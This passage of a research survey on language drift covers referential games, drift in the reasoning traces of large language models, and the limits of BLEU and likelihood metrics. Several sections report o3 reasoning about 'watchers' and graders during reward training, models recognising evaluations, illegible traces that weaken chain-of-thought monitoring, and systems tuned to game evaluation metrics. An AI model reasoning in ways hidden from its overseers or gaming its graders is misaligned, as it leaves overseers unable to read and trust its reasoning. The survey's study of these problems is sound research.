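Reward training made the strategy more human in one respect. After a "yes" to a question such as "is it a donut?", people then asked about a property of the object 89 percent of the time. The reward-trained questioner did so 99 percent of the time, and the older imitation-only system 68 percent. The reward-trained questioner had thus learned to narrow down a category once it found the right one, though it then asked about little except position.

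Cooperative learning produced a similar rise in success without this shift. The comparison is imperfect, because the guesser learned as well, whereas Strub and colleagues had frozen theirs. But during training, the mix of questions moved away from the human mix whenever the system learned from its own games, and moved back each time the questioner trained on human questions. It moved away even though the question-writing part wasn't learning at the time, because changes to the shared part altered its input.

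### Does richer language win more games?

Testoni and Bernardi combined five measures into a score called linguistic divergence, which is zero for human dialogues. Two concern repetition: the share of games with a repeated question and the BLEU overlap between questions in the same game. The other three measure how evenly the questioner uses its words, how much of the learnable vocabulary it uses, and how many content words it shares with a human dialogue about the same target. All five have equal weight, so repetition makes up 40 percent of the score.

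The reward-trained questioner had the highest divergence of the three tested on this game, 0.67. It used 12.7 percent of the learnable vocabulary, compared with 36.4 percent for the cooperative system and 73.0 percent for people. The cooperative system had a divergence of 0.36, but its win rate was only about three percentage points higher. Across the models and games in the study, success and divergence were almost unrelated.

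The imitation-only systems' success rates levelled off during training while their language was still becoming more human. A researcher who keeps the version with the best task score may therefore choose one whose language is poor because it hasn't had time to improve. This can look like drift, although the questioner hasn't moved away from human language.

To see whether better questions would help, Testoni and Bernardi gave human dialogues, instead of the system's own, to the guesser from the shared network trained only by imitation. The guesser's success rate rose from 52.1 to 60.6 percent. When they kept the human questions but let the network answer them, the rate was about 58 percent, so most of the improvement came from the questions.

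They suggest that rare words would help in particular. People used at least one rare word in 10 percent of test games, and the guesser was 13.8 points less accurate on these games even when it read the human dialogue. But these games also had more objects and longer dialogues, so the rare words may only be a sign that the games were harder.

The guesser also has to understand the words. In one game, it failed with a person's dialogue, which asked whether a sandwich had an orange toothpick in it, but succeeded with the network's own dialogue, which asked "Is it on the right?" instead. The toothpick question would have helped a human partner.

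### Later systems

Repetition was partly due to the questioner's design. Pang and Wang (2019), in *Visual Dialogue State Tracking for Question Generation*, gave the questioner a running estimate of which object was the target, updated after every answer. They report that repeated questions fell from more than 50 percent in earlier systems to 21.9 percent.

*Guessing State Tracking for Visual Dialogue* (2020) combined that questioner with a better guesser and reached 83.3 percent success on new targets in training photographs. It describes this as approaching the human rate of 84.4 percent, but that rate counts unfinished games as failures. People who finished their games succeeded 91 percent of the time.

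Newer games use large vision-language models. In *Vision-Language Model Dialog Games for Self-Improvement* (2025), the questioner chooses among four images and is prompted to ask objective, factual questions that reveal as much as possible about the target. Such an instruction can change the mix of question types without any training, so a test for drift in such a game must keep the prompt fixed.

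### Whether narrowing is drift

A questioner that asks only "is it a person?" and "is it on the left?" can have perfect grammar, use every word in its ordinary sense and be easy for a person to answer. So its narrowness isn't structural, semantic or pragmatic drift, though it still counts as language drift in the broad sense if reward training caused it. The rise in location questions and the smaller vocabulary under sampling fit that description. The repetition mostly doesn't, since it was there before reward training.

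Log-likelihood does not help detect any of this. A language model that scores each question separately gives "is it on the left?" the same score every time it is asked, and common questions score well. Strub and colleagues saw a related problem with beam search, which made the questioner model keep generating questions instead of stopping. Nearly every question begins with "is it", and these predictable words raise the average likelihood enough that another question scores higher than ending the dialogue. RealNLL should be more sensitive, because the missing colour questions would affect its score.

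Repetition could become pragmatic drift if it started to carry information. The guesser takes the whole dialogue as input, and four copies of "is it in top? yes" might move its choice further up the picture than one would. A questioner trained for reward could learn to use that, even though a person would learn nothing from the repeats. Rerunning the same guesser with the repeats deleted would show whether they affect its choice.

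## Drift in the reasoning text of large language models

A large language model that reasons before it answers first writes text called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, then gives an answer that depends on both the question and that text. Unlike the speakers in the games described so far, it writes this text mainly for itself, so it is also the listener. The model uses the same weights to write and read the text, so training changes how it does both at once.

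Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks only the final answer. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the trace and $y$ the correct answer, the expected reward is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, z).$$

The trace affects the reward only through the answer it leads to, so the reward does not require the trace to stay readable. The relabelling argument from the word games applies less well here, because the same weights process both the trace and the question. A model that swapped "red" and "blue" in its traces would still have to understand both words normally in the question.

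People use reasoning traces to check what a model intends to do, so the traces need to be readable. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a GPT-5 trace, found by the AI evaluation organisation METR, that contains lines such as "Ear illusions." and "But forging above".

### Three theorems

Sullivan and Koller define language drift as a model's expected KL divergence from human language:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(z, y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(z, y \mid x)\big)\big].$$

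$P$ is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write. Nobody can compute it, so the proofs treat it as unknown but fixed. Like RealNLL, this measure rises when a model assigns low probability to text that people write. A model that always wrote the same flawless solution would therefore show large drift by this measure, even though anyone could read the solution.

Sullivan and Koller's first theorem states that drift has no upper limit under RLVR. To prove it, they imagine a model that always writes the trace people are least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be correct. Mixing more and more of this model into the original never lowers the reward, but it increases the drift without limit.

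According to the second theorem, drift does have a finite limit under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates a fixed set of worked solutions. The proof assumes that the model's fit to those solutions never gets worse during training. The third theorem is that for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher reward.

As Sullivan and Koller note, the proof for RLVR shows only that badly drifted models with high rewards exist, not that training will find them. The limit for supervised training may also be too large to matter in practice. Their formula includes the largest ratio of a text's probability in human language to its probability in the training data. If each token of some 100-token trace were twice as likely in human language as in the training data, that ratio would be at least $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

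### Does readable reasoning cost reward?

The theorem about caps on drift has the most serious practical implication. Sullivan and Koller take it to suggest that developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance. But their definition counts changes in the answers as well as in the wording, and the divergence for each question is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(z \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(z \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y \mid x, z) \,\|\, \pi(y \mid x, z)\big)\big].$$

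The first part of the definition measures drift in the reasoning traces, and the second measures drift in the answers that follow them. The theorem would hold even if the first part were always zero. To earn the maximum reward, a model must always give the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, so a model that never does has infinite drift under this definition.

For example, suppose people get a yes-or-no question right 80 percent of the time, whatever reasoning they write first. A model that writes the same traces but is right 99 percent of the time has a drift of 0.43. If it is wrong only once in a million times, its drift is 2.26. The drift keeps growing as the model makes fewer errors, even though the wording of its reasoning hasn't changed.

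Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection and reply that a change in the answers alone is still language drift. On a task that people find very hard, human traces mostly lead to wrong answers. If a model writes such a trace and then answers correctly, it must be interpreting the trace differently than a person would. That would be semantic or pragmatic drift, and it would make the trace misleading.

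The model could instead write only the kinds of traces that people write when they succeed. Leaving out the failed attempts would count as drift under the definition, but every trace would still be readable. The theorem therefore doesn't show that readable reasoning must reduce reward. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that it also doesn't establish how much drift a practical task requires, and they haven't yet tested it experimentally.

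### The legibility experiment

Sullivan and Koller's experiment tests a different claim, that drift occurs when a task is new to the model. If a model can already solve a task, reward training mostly makes its existing behaviour more frequent. Otherwise the model has to discover new behaviour, and they suspect that new ways of writing arise as a side effect.

They used three small models, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. All were base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. They trained each model on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems with worked solutions. They used RLVR and supervised fine-tuning separately, with five random seeds for each combination of model and method, for a total of 30 runs.

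Before training, the models often answered a question and then invented another, so the researchers counted correct first answers as well as correct last ones. By this count, Qwen could already solve 61 percent of the problems and mainly needed to learn when to stop.

To measure legibility, the researchers cut each trace at ten points, from 0 to 90 percent of its length. They gave each partial trace, without the question, to three other small models, which predicted the final answer. A prediction counted as a success if it matched the original model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. A second test replaced the three models with the other four runs of the same model and training method.

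The legibility figures in the table are the area under the curve for RLVR minus the area for supervised training. A negative figure means the RLVR traces were harder to follow.

| Model | Correct before training | After RLVR | After supervised training | Difference, outside readers | Difference, other runs as readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
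| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

When the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy, the differences for outside readers were −0.28, −0.18 and 0.01, so unequal skill at maths doesn't explain the result.

The size of these differences is less clear. Readers can rarely guess an answer from the first half of a trace, so an area of 0.56 would be impossible if the whole trace had a length of 1. The calculation presumably treats neighbouring cuts as one unit apart. If so, −0.24 means an average gap of less than three percentage points, though the gap may be larger near the end of the trace.

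The results fit the hypothesis, since Qwen was the only model that could already solve most of the problems and the only one that showed no drift by this measure. But one model is weak evidence, because Qwen may differ from the others in many ways. Llama and Gemma also became more accurate with supervised training than with RLVR, so the more readable version of each was also the more accurate. This matches the translation relay, where speakers that kept more of their English also did better at the task. It doesn't disprove the theorem about caps, because the supervised models had worked solutions to learn from.

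### Runs that read each other poorly

Llama and Gemma were worse at reading each other's reasoning after RLVR than after supervised training. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction, so even a model trained on the same tasks may be unable to monitor another model's reasoning.

At least part of this has a simpler explanation. The supervised runs all imitated the same worked solutions, so they shared a style, whereas the RLVR runs had no shared text to imitate. Outside readers also found the RLVR traces harder to read, by a wider margin, so the traces may just be harder for everyone. A more direct test would compare how well each run reads its own traces and those of the other runs.

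### What guessing the answer can show

A legibility test combines grammar, meaning and use into one score. In one problem, Lily makes 50 friends and Amy makes 20 more than Lily. After RLVR, Gemma wrote that Lily's total was 50 + 50 = 100, then added 20 to get the right answer, 120. The statement about Lily is false, but a reader who follows the arithmetic will guess 120, so the trace will count as legible.

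A readable trace can also get a low score. After RLVR, Llama often began by restating the problem in sentences such as "The number of customers he has on Tuesday is 8." These restatements are good English, but they may delay the calculation that lets a reader guess the answer.

Sullivan and Koller see a change in meaning in another of Llama's traces, which calls the $100 charge for grooming a dog "the cost of the dog". This could be semantic drift, but it could also be an ordinary mistake by a small model. A supervised Gemma model wrote "15 - 15 = 5" on the way to a correct answer, so models can produce nonsense without RLVR. To show semantic drift, researchers would need to find the same wrong term in many problems and check that it was absent before training.

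Another limitation is that the reader models had only 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Sullivan and Koller argue that three different models are unlikely to have drifted in the same way, so their average gives a rough estimate of human language. But averaging doesn't remove weaknesses that all three share, and a person might easily follow a trace that none of them can. Models might also follow traces that people can't, since Sullivan and Koller cite Zhu and colleagues (2026), who prompted models to compress text into a form that models could read but people couldn't.

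The researchers checked whether the models used their traces by replacing a trace with one of similar length from another problem. The original answer became less probable in every run, but in one of the Gemma runs in the matched comparison its probability fell by only 0.05, so the model in that run barely relied on its trace.

They acknowledge that their models were small, that they used only one dataset, and that the drift was much milder than in some traces from leading models. Two tests on larger models give different impressions of how readable reasoning is. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had weaker models complete tasks from partial traces, the design Sullivan and Koller drew on. Across 84,000 traces from 12 models, those from the best-performing and most efficient models helped weaker models least.

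In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) instead prompted a capable language model to score traces separately on whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether the trace contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored high. Both findings can be right, because a strong reader can fill in steps that a weak one can't. Neither test compares a model before and after reward training, so a low score might reflect a concise style instead of drift.

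### Mixed languages

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a much larger model, R1-Zero, rewarded only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. It started from a base model and did not imitate worked solutions first. Its accuracy on the AIME maths competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

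R1-Zero's training included a small KL penalty, but the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, or about 25 times over 10,400 steps. A penalty like this slows the model's drift but doesn't keep it close to the language it started with.

For R1, the successor, they first collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning. They also added a language-consistency reward:

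$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}.$$

If ten words of a 200-word English trace were Chinese, the trace would earn 0.95. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

Sullivan and Koller consider that drop in performance consistent with their theorem about caps on drift. It supports the theorem only weakly, because the reward checks only which language each word belongs to. An English trace would still score 1 even if every word had taken on a new meaning, and a correctly used Chinese phrase would lower the score. Language mixing is therefore closest to structural drift. Sullivan and Koller also point out that bilingual people switch languages, so it is unclear whether mixing counts as drift under their definition.

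Mixing has also appeared in a more recent model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes measurements by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. According to the passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, 0.55 percent of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5. This is about 34 times the earlier share, but still only about one token in 180. The count misses words from other languages that use the Latin script, such as French and Spanish, and a comparison of two different models can't show which part of training caused the increase.

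### Nonsense that depended on the server

Arun Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* seemed to show more severe drift. As Sullivan and Koller summarize it, leading models sometimes wrote apparent nonsense within otherwise valid reasoning, and removing those parts considerably lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller infer that the models could use text that people couldn't read.

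Part of this evidence has not held up. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's test of R1 with the model hosted by a different company. Both runs used Jose's code, made three attempts at each of 100 hard science questions, and had GPT-4o score the illegibility of each trace.

| Host | Mean illegibility | Traces scoring 7 or more | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
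|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon, Jose's run | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita, the rerun | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

Forty-two of the 60 most illegible traces in Jose's run led to an incorrect answer. Nostalgebraist suspects that Targon had configured the model badly. If so, the illegible text came from how Targon ran the model rather than from how it was trained, so it wasn't language drift.

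Jose found the rerun convincing and conceded that it undermined some of his paper's claims. He noted that the grader had given inflated illegibility scores to some legible but hard-to-follow reasoning. But he argued that illegible text might still help a model, even if legible text would help it more. Nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun hadn't tested this. The rerun also covered only R1, so Jose's results for other models may still stand. However, a single illegibility score can't show whether a trace has lost its grammar or its words have changed meaning.

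### Watchers and scoreboards

OpenAI's o3 provides better evidence of semantic drift. Comments under *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on reasoning text, quote o3 as writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". They also report word counts from OpenAI and Apollo Research's 2025 anti-scheming study, which tested whether models secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The word "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text. Words like this were more common when o3 answered science questions than when it was tested for scheming.

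These counts show that o3's vocabulary had changed, but they don't show that its words had new meanings. Strings such as "disclaim disclaim" are a sign of structural drift, whatever the words mean.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) compares what the model o3 meant by "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" at different points in its reward training, before any safety training. In five test scenarios, the model rarely used these words at first. Later it used them more often, and more of the uses referred to something outside the scenario, such as whoever might be monitoring or grading the model.

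This looks like semantic drift, and comparing versions of one model ties it to a particular stage of training. But some of the change may be in topic, because the model also began to reason more about how it was being graded. It could refer to a grader's reward more often without changing what "reward" means. The evidence of semantic drift is stronger for "scoreboard" and "aggregator", which people wouldn't normally use for an unseen grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only through extensive manual review, much as Lee and colleagues found "punk" by reading the relay's messages.

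METR noted that GPT-5 sometimes recognized that it was being evaluated but named the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya reply that this may not be a mistake about the source, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation. A reader who took the name literally would draw the wrong conclusion about who was running the test.

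The repetitive strings in o3's reasoning may have a different cause. In the discussion below *The unintelligibility is ours*, a co-author of the anti-scheming study attributes them almost entirely to later safety training, which included supervised training on the reasoning text. If that is right, reward training changed the meanings of words, while supervised training caused the worst damage to the grammar. The theorem that drift under supervised training has a finite limit would still hold, but the limit would offer little protection in practice.

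### Human shorthand

*The unintelligibility is ours* argues that much odd-looking reasoning resembles the notes people write in a hurry. Its author gave DeepSeek V3.2 puzzles about the order of events that were named after animals. As its reasoning went on, the model dropped verbs and spaces and occasionally used Chinese words.

Some of the model's abbreviations made its traces longer, even though DeepSeek had penalized long traces during training, which might have favored a more efficient language. The model shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out in full. Another model's trace contained a Chinese phrase in which one character had been replaced by a wrong one that sounds the same, a typical mistake when people type Chinese by pronunciation. A model would pick up such a mistake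 from human text, but it is hard to see why it would invent one to save space.

This is good evidence against an efficient private code, but it doesn't rule out drift, which can occur without making messages shorter. The author concedes this in the comments. The essay also compares early and late parts of the same traces, so it doesn't show how reward training changed the model's language.

In the same discussion, the anti-scheming co-author argues that one should expect semantic drift from reward training unless developers prevent it. On this view, models with readable reasoning may have had some training that kept it readable. Nostalgebraist objects that one could explain away any readable model this way, and says that o3's reasoning is far stranger than that of models from many other developers.

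Studying finished models can't settle this disagreement, because developers rarely disclose everything that affected the reasoning text. A better test would compare several models before and after reward training, with no other training on their reasoning in between. The comparison of o3 versions comes close, but it covers only one model.

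## Whether likelihood and reference overlap can certify meaning

Most of the games use log-likelihood, BLEU or both, and neither score needs human judges. Both drop when the English is badly broken. But neither can show that a speaker's language hasn't drifted, because neither can show that the messages keep their ordinary English meaning.

### Shuffled messages get the same likelihood

Suppose a speaker sends the messages $m_1, \dots, m_N$ for $N$ pictures. Now hand out the same messages in a random order, so that picture $i$ gets $m_{\sigma(i)}$, where $\sigma$ is the new order. Then

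$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(m_{\sigma(i)}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(m_i).$$

The picture of the girl feeding a duck may now be paired with "a man is repairing a bicycle". Almost every message is false, but the average log-likelihood is unchanged because the same terms are being summed.

A better language model wouldn't help, because the equation holds for any $p$. It also holds for any other quantity computed from the messages alone, such as vocabulary size, and for fluency ratings from people who don't see the pictures.

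Likelihood can detect some semantic drift. A drifting speaker writes new sentences rather than shuffling messages, and a wrong word often makes a sentence less plausible. A good language model will give "a girl is feeding a kettle" a lower probability than the same sentence with "duck". But likelihood measures how plausible a sentence is, not whether it is true. If a speaker swapped "left" and "right", its sentences would be about as probable as before, but every one that mentioned a side would be wrong. Likelihood also penalizes true descriptions of unusual scenes, such as "a dog is riding a skateboard".

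The shuffling argument doesn't apply to RealNLL, the reverse measure that Lu and colleagues added in their follow-up, because RealNLL scores each human translation together with its own French source. A speaker that has begun to call children "punks" will give "child" a lower probability when it translates "enfant", so its RealNLL will get worse.

### The speaker with the best possible likelihood

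A speaker's average log-likelihood can't exceed that of the most probable message. A speaker can therefore reach the maximum by sending that message for every picture, but then the listener learns nothing about which picture the speaker saw.

The earlier "grill" and "barbecue" example was a milder case, in which a speaker scored better than people by nearly always using the more common word.

Scoring better than human text is therefore a warning sign. Generating text for high probability tends to make it bland or repetitive, a problem known as text degeneration. The relay speaker with only a language-model reward showed a mild form of this, overusing common tokens and stray quotation marks. Detecting the problem from likelihood alone requires the score of human messages under the same language model. Lazaridou and colleagues don't report that score for the human captions in their game, so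 we can't tell whether their greedy captioner, which had the best likelihood, wrote more predictable sentences than people do.

Likelihood can penalize repetition, as it did with the relay's "table table table", probably because the language model had seen little text like that. But it doesn't detect whole questions repeated from turn to turn, as in the object-guessing game.

The training text of the language model matters too. For two language models $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, the scores of a message differ by

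$$\log Q_1(m) - \log Q_2(m) = \log \frac{Q_1(m)}{Q_2(m)}.$$

If a model trained on captions assigns "a man in a blue shirt" a thousand times the probability that a model trained on Wikipedia does, the phrase's log-likelihood is 6.9 higher under the caption model, whatever the picture shows. A speaker that moves from the style of lectures to the style of captions can therefore score better under one model and worse under the other without changing what any word means. Lee and colleagues plotted likelihood under a Wikipedia model, whereas Lu and colleagues used a caption model in their first rerun of the relay, so their figures can't be compared.

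### A wrong noun and a synonym get the same BLEU score

BLEU compares each message with a reference for the same input, so shuffling the messages normally lowers the score. It can still fail to separate true messages from false ones. For the relay's reference "a child sitting on a rock formation", the table gives the share of each message's one- to four-word sequences that also occur in the reference.

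| Message | One word | Two words | Three words | Four words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a punk sitting on a rock formation" | 6/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 64 |
| "a kid sitting on a rock formation" | 6/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 64 |
| "no child sitting on a rock formation" | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 81 |
| "a kid sits atop a boulder" | 2/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0/3 | 0 |

"Kid" gets the same score as "punk" because each breaks the same sequences, so no cut-off could accept one and reject the other. The faithful paraphrase in the last row shares only its two "a"s with the reference. It scores zero, because the whole score is zero if any of the four shares is. SacreBLEU, a standard implementation, replaces zeros with small positive values by default, but this raises the paraphrase's score only to about 8.

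The sentence with "no" contradicts the reference but scores highest, because the first word of a sentence belongs to fewer sequences than a word in the middle. If only the first or last word of an $n$-word message is wrong, the fractions cancel and leave

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \left(\frac{n-4}{n}\right)^{1/4},$$

which is 81 for seven words, 90 for 12 and 95 for 20. One wrong word can reverse the meaning of a long sentence at almost no cost.

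Word order is another weakness. If the reference is "the man in the red hat watches the woman with the dog", then "the man in the red hat observes the woman with the dog" scores 73. "The woman with the dog observes the man in the red hat" also scores 73, although it reverses who is watching whom. The two long phrases match the reference in either order, and only the word sequences that contain "observes" fail to match.

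Extra references would help with synonyms, since one of them might contain "kid", but no list of references can include every correct wording. They wouldn't help with the reversed sentence unless BLEU's treatment of word order also changed.

### How an average hides one swapped word

Suppose a test set has 1,000 captions of 12 words each, and 35 of them contain "child". A speaker reproduces every caption, except that it always writes "punk" for "child". It misses 35 of 12,000 single words and at most 70 of 11,000 pairs, 105 of 10,000 triples and 140 of 9,000 quadruples, so its BLEU score is still at least 99.1.

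The relay speaker's BLEU score started at 27.18, far from perfect. If the swap destroyed the same proportion of its matching sequences, the score would fall by about 0.24 points. The speaker actually wrote "punk" in only 15 of 35 cases, which would lower the score by about 0.10. The smallest standard deviation that Lee and colleagues report between training runs for English BLEU is 0.28, so even the drop from a complete swap would be too small to distinguish from variation between runs.

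RealNLL dilutes the change in the same way. If the probability of "child" fell from 0.8 to 0.01 wherever it was the right word, each case would add $\ln 80$, about 4.4, to the total. Spread over 12,000 words, 35 such cases would add only 0.013 per word.

The references are enough to find the swap. One can count how often the speaker uses each common word when the reference contains it, and compare the counts before and after reward training. A speaker that stopped using "child" in nearly half of the relevant captions would stand out. Someone would still have to read those messages, since the speaker might have switched to a synonym, but there would be 35 of them instead of 1,000.

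### How well BLEU agrees with human ratings

Machine translation researchers have questioned BLEU since at least 2006, when Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn re-evaluated its role in the field in a paper cited by *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024). *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) lists sensitivity to valid paraphrase among BLEU's known limitations, and reports that the 2022 evaluation at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) recommended moving beyond overlap metrics.

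WMT compares automatic metrics with human ratings each year. The metrics include BLEU, learned metrics (neural networks trained to predict human ratings), and large language models prompted to judge translations. COMET-22, a widely used learned metric, takes the source, the translation and the reference as input.

*Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) ranked 26 metrics on three language pairs, and BLEU came 23rd. Professional translators or trained raters had marked each error in the translations and classified it as major or minor.

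A larger evaluation a year later found different results. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) tested metrics on 14 language pairs with references. The table shows how closely the metrics agreed with human ratings, with higher numbers being better. The 2024 column combines the ranking of whole translation systems with the ranking of individual translations, which the 2025 columns separate. The last column excludes systems that developers may have tuned to score well on automatic metrics.

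| Metric | 2024, combined | 2025, whole systems | 2025, individual translations | 2025, systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.589 | 0.770 | 0.543 | 0.769 |
| COMET-22 | 0.688 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.770 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.650 | 0.572 | 0.494 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | – | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.840 |

In 2025, BLEU ranked systems better than COMET-22 did and was about as good on individual translations. Lavie and colleagues call the simple metrics' strong results surprising and don't fully explain them, but they note that the texts were harder and longer than before and the languages more varied. GPT-4.1 was the best metric for ranking systems but did worse than BLEU on individual translations. These are the latest results; the next conference is on 28–29 October (WMT, 2026).

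The row for sentinel-cand matters most for language drift. This metric, designed to expose weaknesses in the evaluation, scores a translation without the source or the reference. The shuffling argument applies to it, so it can't test whether a translation is faithful. Yet in 2024 it agreed with human ratings better than BLEU did.

A metric that rewards fluency can agree well with human judgments across ordinary translation systems, presumably because systems that write fluently also tend to translate accurately. Reward training can break that link. For example, the relay speaker with a language-model reward wrote more probable English that left out colours. The same metric can therefore fail on a speaker that has drifted.

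The 2024 evaluation also tested BLEU on individual translations, by checking how often a metric agreed with people about which of two translations of the same source was better, or that they were equally good. Another sentinel metric uses only the source, so it scores every pair as a tie. It matched the human judgments 42.9 percent of the time for English–German, 68.0 percent for English–Spanish and 43.5 percent for Japanese–Chinese. BLEU matched them 43.1, 68.0 and 43.5 percent of the time, so it was almost no help in deciding which of two translations was better.

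BLEU did better on this test in 2025, scoring 54.3 percent. The source-only metric scored 19.3 percent, which suggests that human ties were much rarer and that picking a winner at random would have been right about 40 percent of the time. BLEU was clearly above that, but it still made many wrong decisions about individual sentences.

### Learned metrics and single wrong words

Unlike BLEU, a learned metric can in principle score "kid" above "punk" when the reference word is "child", because its network can treat "kid" and "child" as similar. It is less certain whether such metrics reliably detect a single wrong word.

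The closest evidence comes from a second task in the 2025 evaluation, in which systems had to mark the exact words that were wrong. In an example from Lavie and colleagues, the Italian for "We don't speak Italian" is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!", and a system should mark only the errors. The F1 score combines the share of marked text that is wrong with the share of wrong text that the system marks.

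The best system averaged 13.5 percent. A second human annotator, scored against the first, averaged 47.5 percent on the 14 language pairs with two annotations. On Czech–German, where most errors are short and isolated, the best system reached 15.1 percent and the second annotator 35.0 percent. On English–Italian, the figures were 11.9 and 30.6 percent.

The systems were clearly worse than people at marking wrong words, although people also often disagreed about which words were wrong. Marking an error is harder than lowering a score for it, so a metric could fail this test and still score a sentence lower for a wrong noun. But a researcher can't tell from a slightly lower overall score that "punk" has replaced "child".

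Learned metrics can also miss much larger errors. According to Lavie and colleagues, test sets designed to expose weaknesses showed that current metrics were susceptible to fluent text with irrelevant content. Shuffling produces this kind of text. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) added artificial examples to their metric's training data to make it more robust. That can help with failures a developer has anticipated, but a drifting pair of agents may produce new ones.

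### When the metric becomes the reward

A metric is less trustworthy once a speaker has trained to raise it. Suppose each message's score is the sum of its true quality and an error, and that the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. If a message is chosen because it scores two points above average, its expected quality is only one point above average, and the other point is error. Reward training can widen this gap, because the speaker also learns to write new messages whose scores overstate their quality.

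The last column of the table shows this effect in translation. Lavie and colleagues kept only systems that were unlikely to have been trained on metrics, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22's agreement with human judgments then rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's hardly changed, so BLEU lost its lead.

Removing systems also changes how hard the rest are to rank, and a few metrics with no obvious connection to tuning moved by as much as 0.09. A gain in one metric is therefore weak evidence. Better evidence is that many metrics related to COMET improved while BLEU and the strongest language-model judges barely moved. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric that played a role in its training.

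Sentinel-cand gained even more, from 0.572 to 0.684. This may be because the tuned systems had learned to write text that looks good by itself without becoming more accurate. That would resemble what happened in the relay under the language-model reward, but the researchers don't test this explanation.

Freitag and colleagues note that developers also optimize for metrics by using them to pick the best of several candidate translations, which can introduce biases similar to those from training. Using several metrics or a language-model judge doesn't fully solve the problem. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that learned metrics tend to agree with one another, and that developers may have tuned their systems on language-model judges too. It treats its automatic ranking as provisional until the human results arrive.

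Some of the relay's likelihood scores have this problem. Lee and colleagues measured NLL with a model trained on the same Wikipedia text used for the language-model reward in some runs. In those runs, a good NLL mostly shows that training worked as intended. English BLEU is a more independent check, because no speaker trained to raise it. Lee and colleagues had ruled out BLEU as a reward because it is meant for collections of text rather than single sentences.

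### Large falls as an alarm

The relay also provides the best defence of BLEU. When the BLEU score of the unconstrained speaker's English fell from 27.18 to 12.38, the speaker's messages had in fact become hard to read.

In the 2025 WMT evaluation, a difference of 3.0 BLEU points between two systems gave 80 percent confidence that human ratings would also differ significantly. The 2024 thresholds were 1.4 for Japanese–Chinese, 5.4 for English–German and 11 for English–Spanish. Freitag and colleagues found the estimates for BLEU less reliable than those for most other metrics, but the relay's fall of 14.8 points exceeds all of these thresholds.

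Smaller differences are harder to interpret. The image reward raised English BLEU by at most 2.02 points when the speaker also had a language-model reward. In the 2025 evaluation, a BLEU difference of 0.87 was usually enough to be statistically significant. A difference of one or two points may therefore be a real change in BLEU that people would not notice.

Lee and colleagues measure drift by the relative change in English BLEU rather than its level. This makes sense because much of the level has nothing to do with drift. A speaker that scores 27 may be making mistakes, or it may be using correct words that the reference doesn't contain. If it paraphrases in the same way throughout training, comparing its score with an earlier one removes much of that effect. A constant mismatch in subject or style cancels out in the same way.

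Overlap with reference text is an unreliable measure of meaning when the style changes. The unconstrained relay speaker lost 54 percent of its English BLEU. The captioner that Dessì and colleagues trained against a frozen listener lost 46 percent, mostly by moving away from the style of alt text. Yet its captions became more useful to people. The two drops are similar, so BLEU alone couldn't have shown which speaker had become harder to understand.

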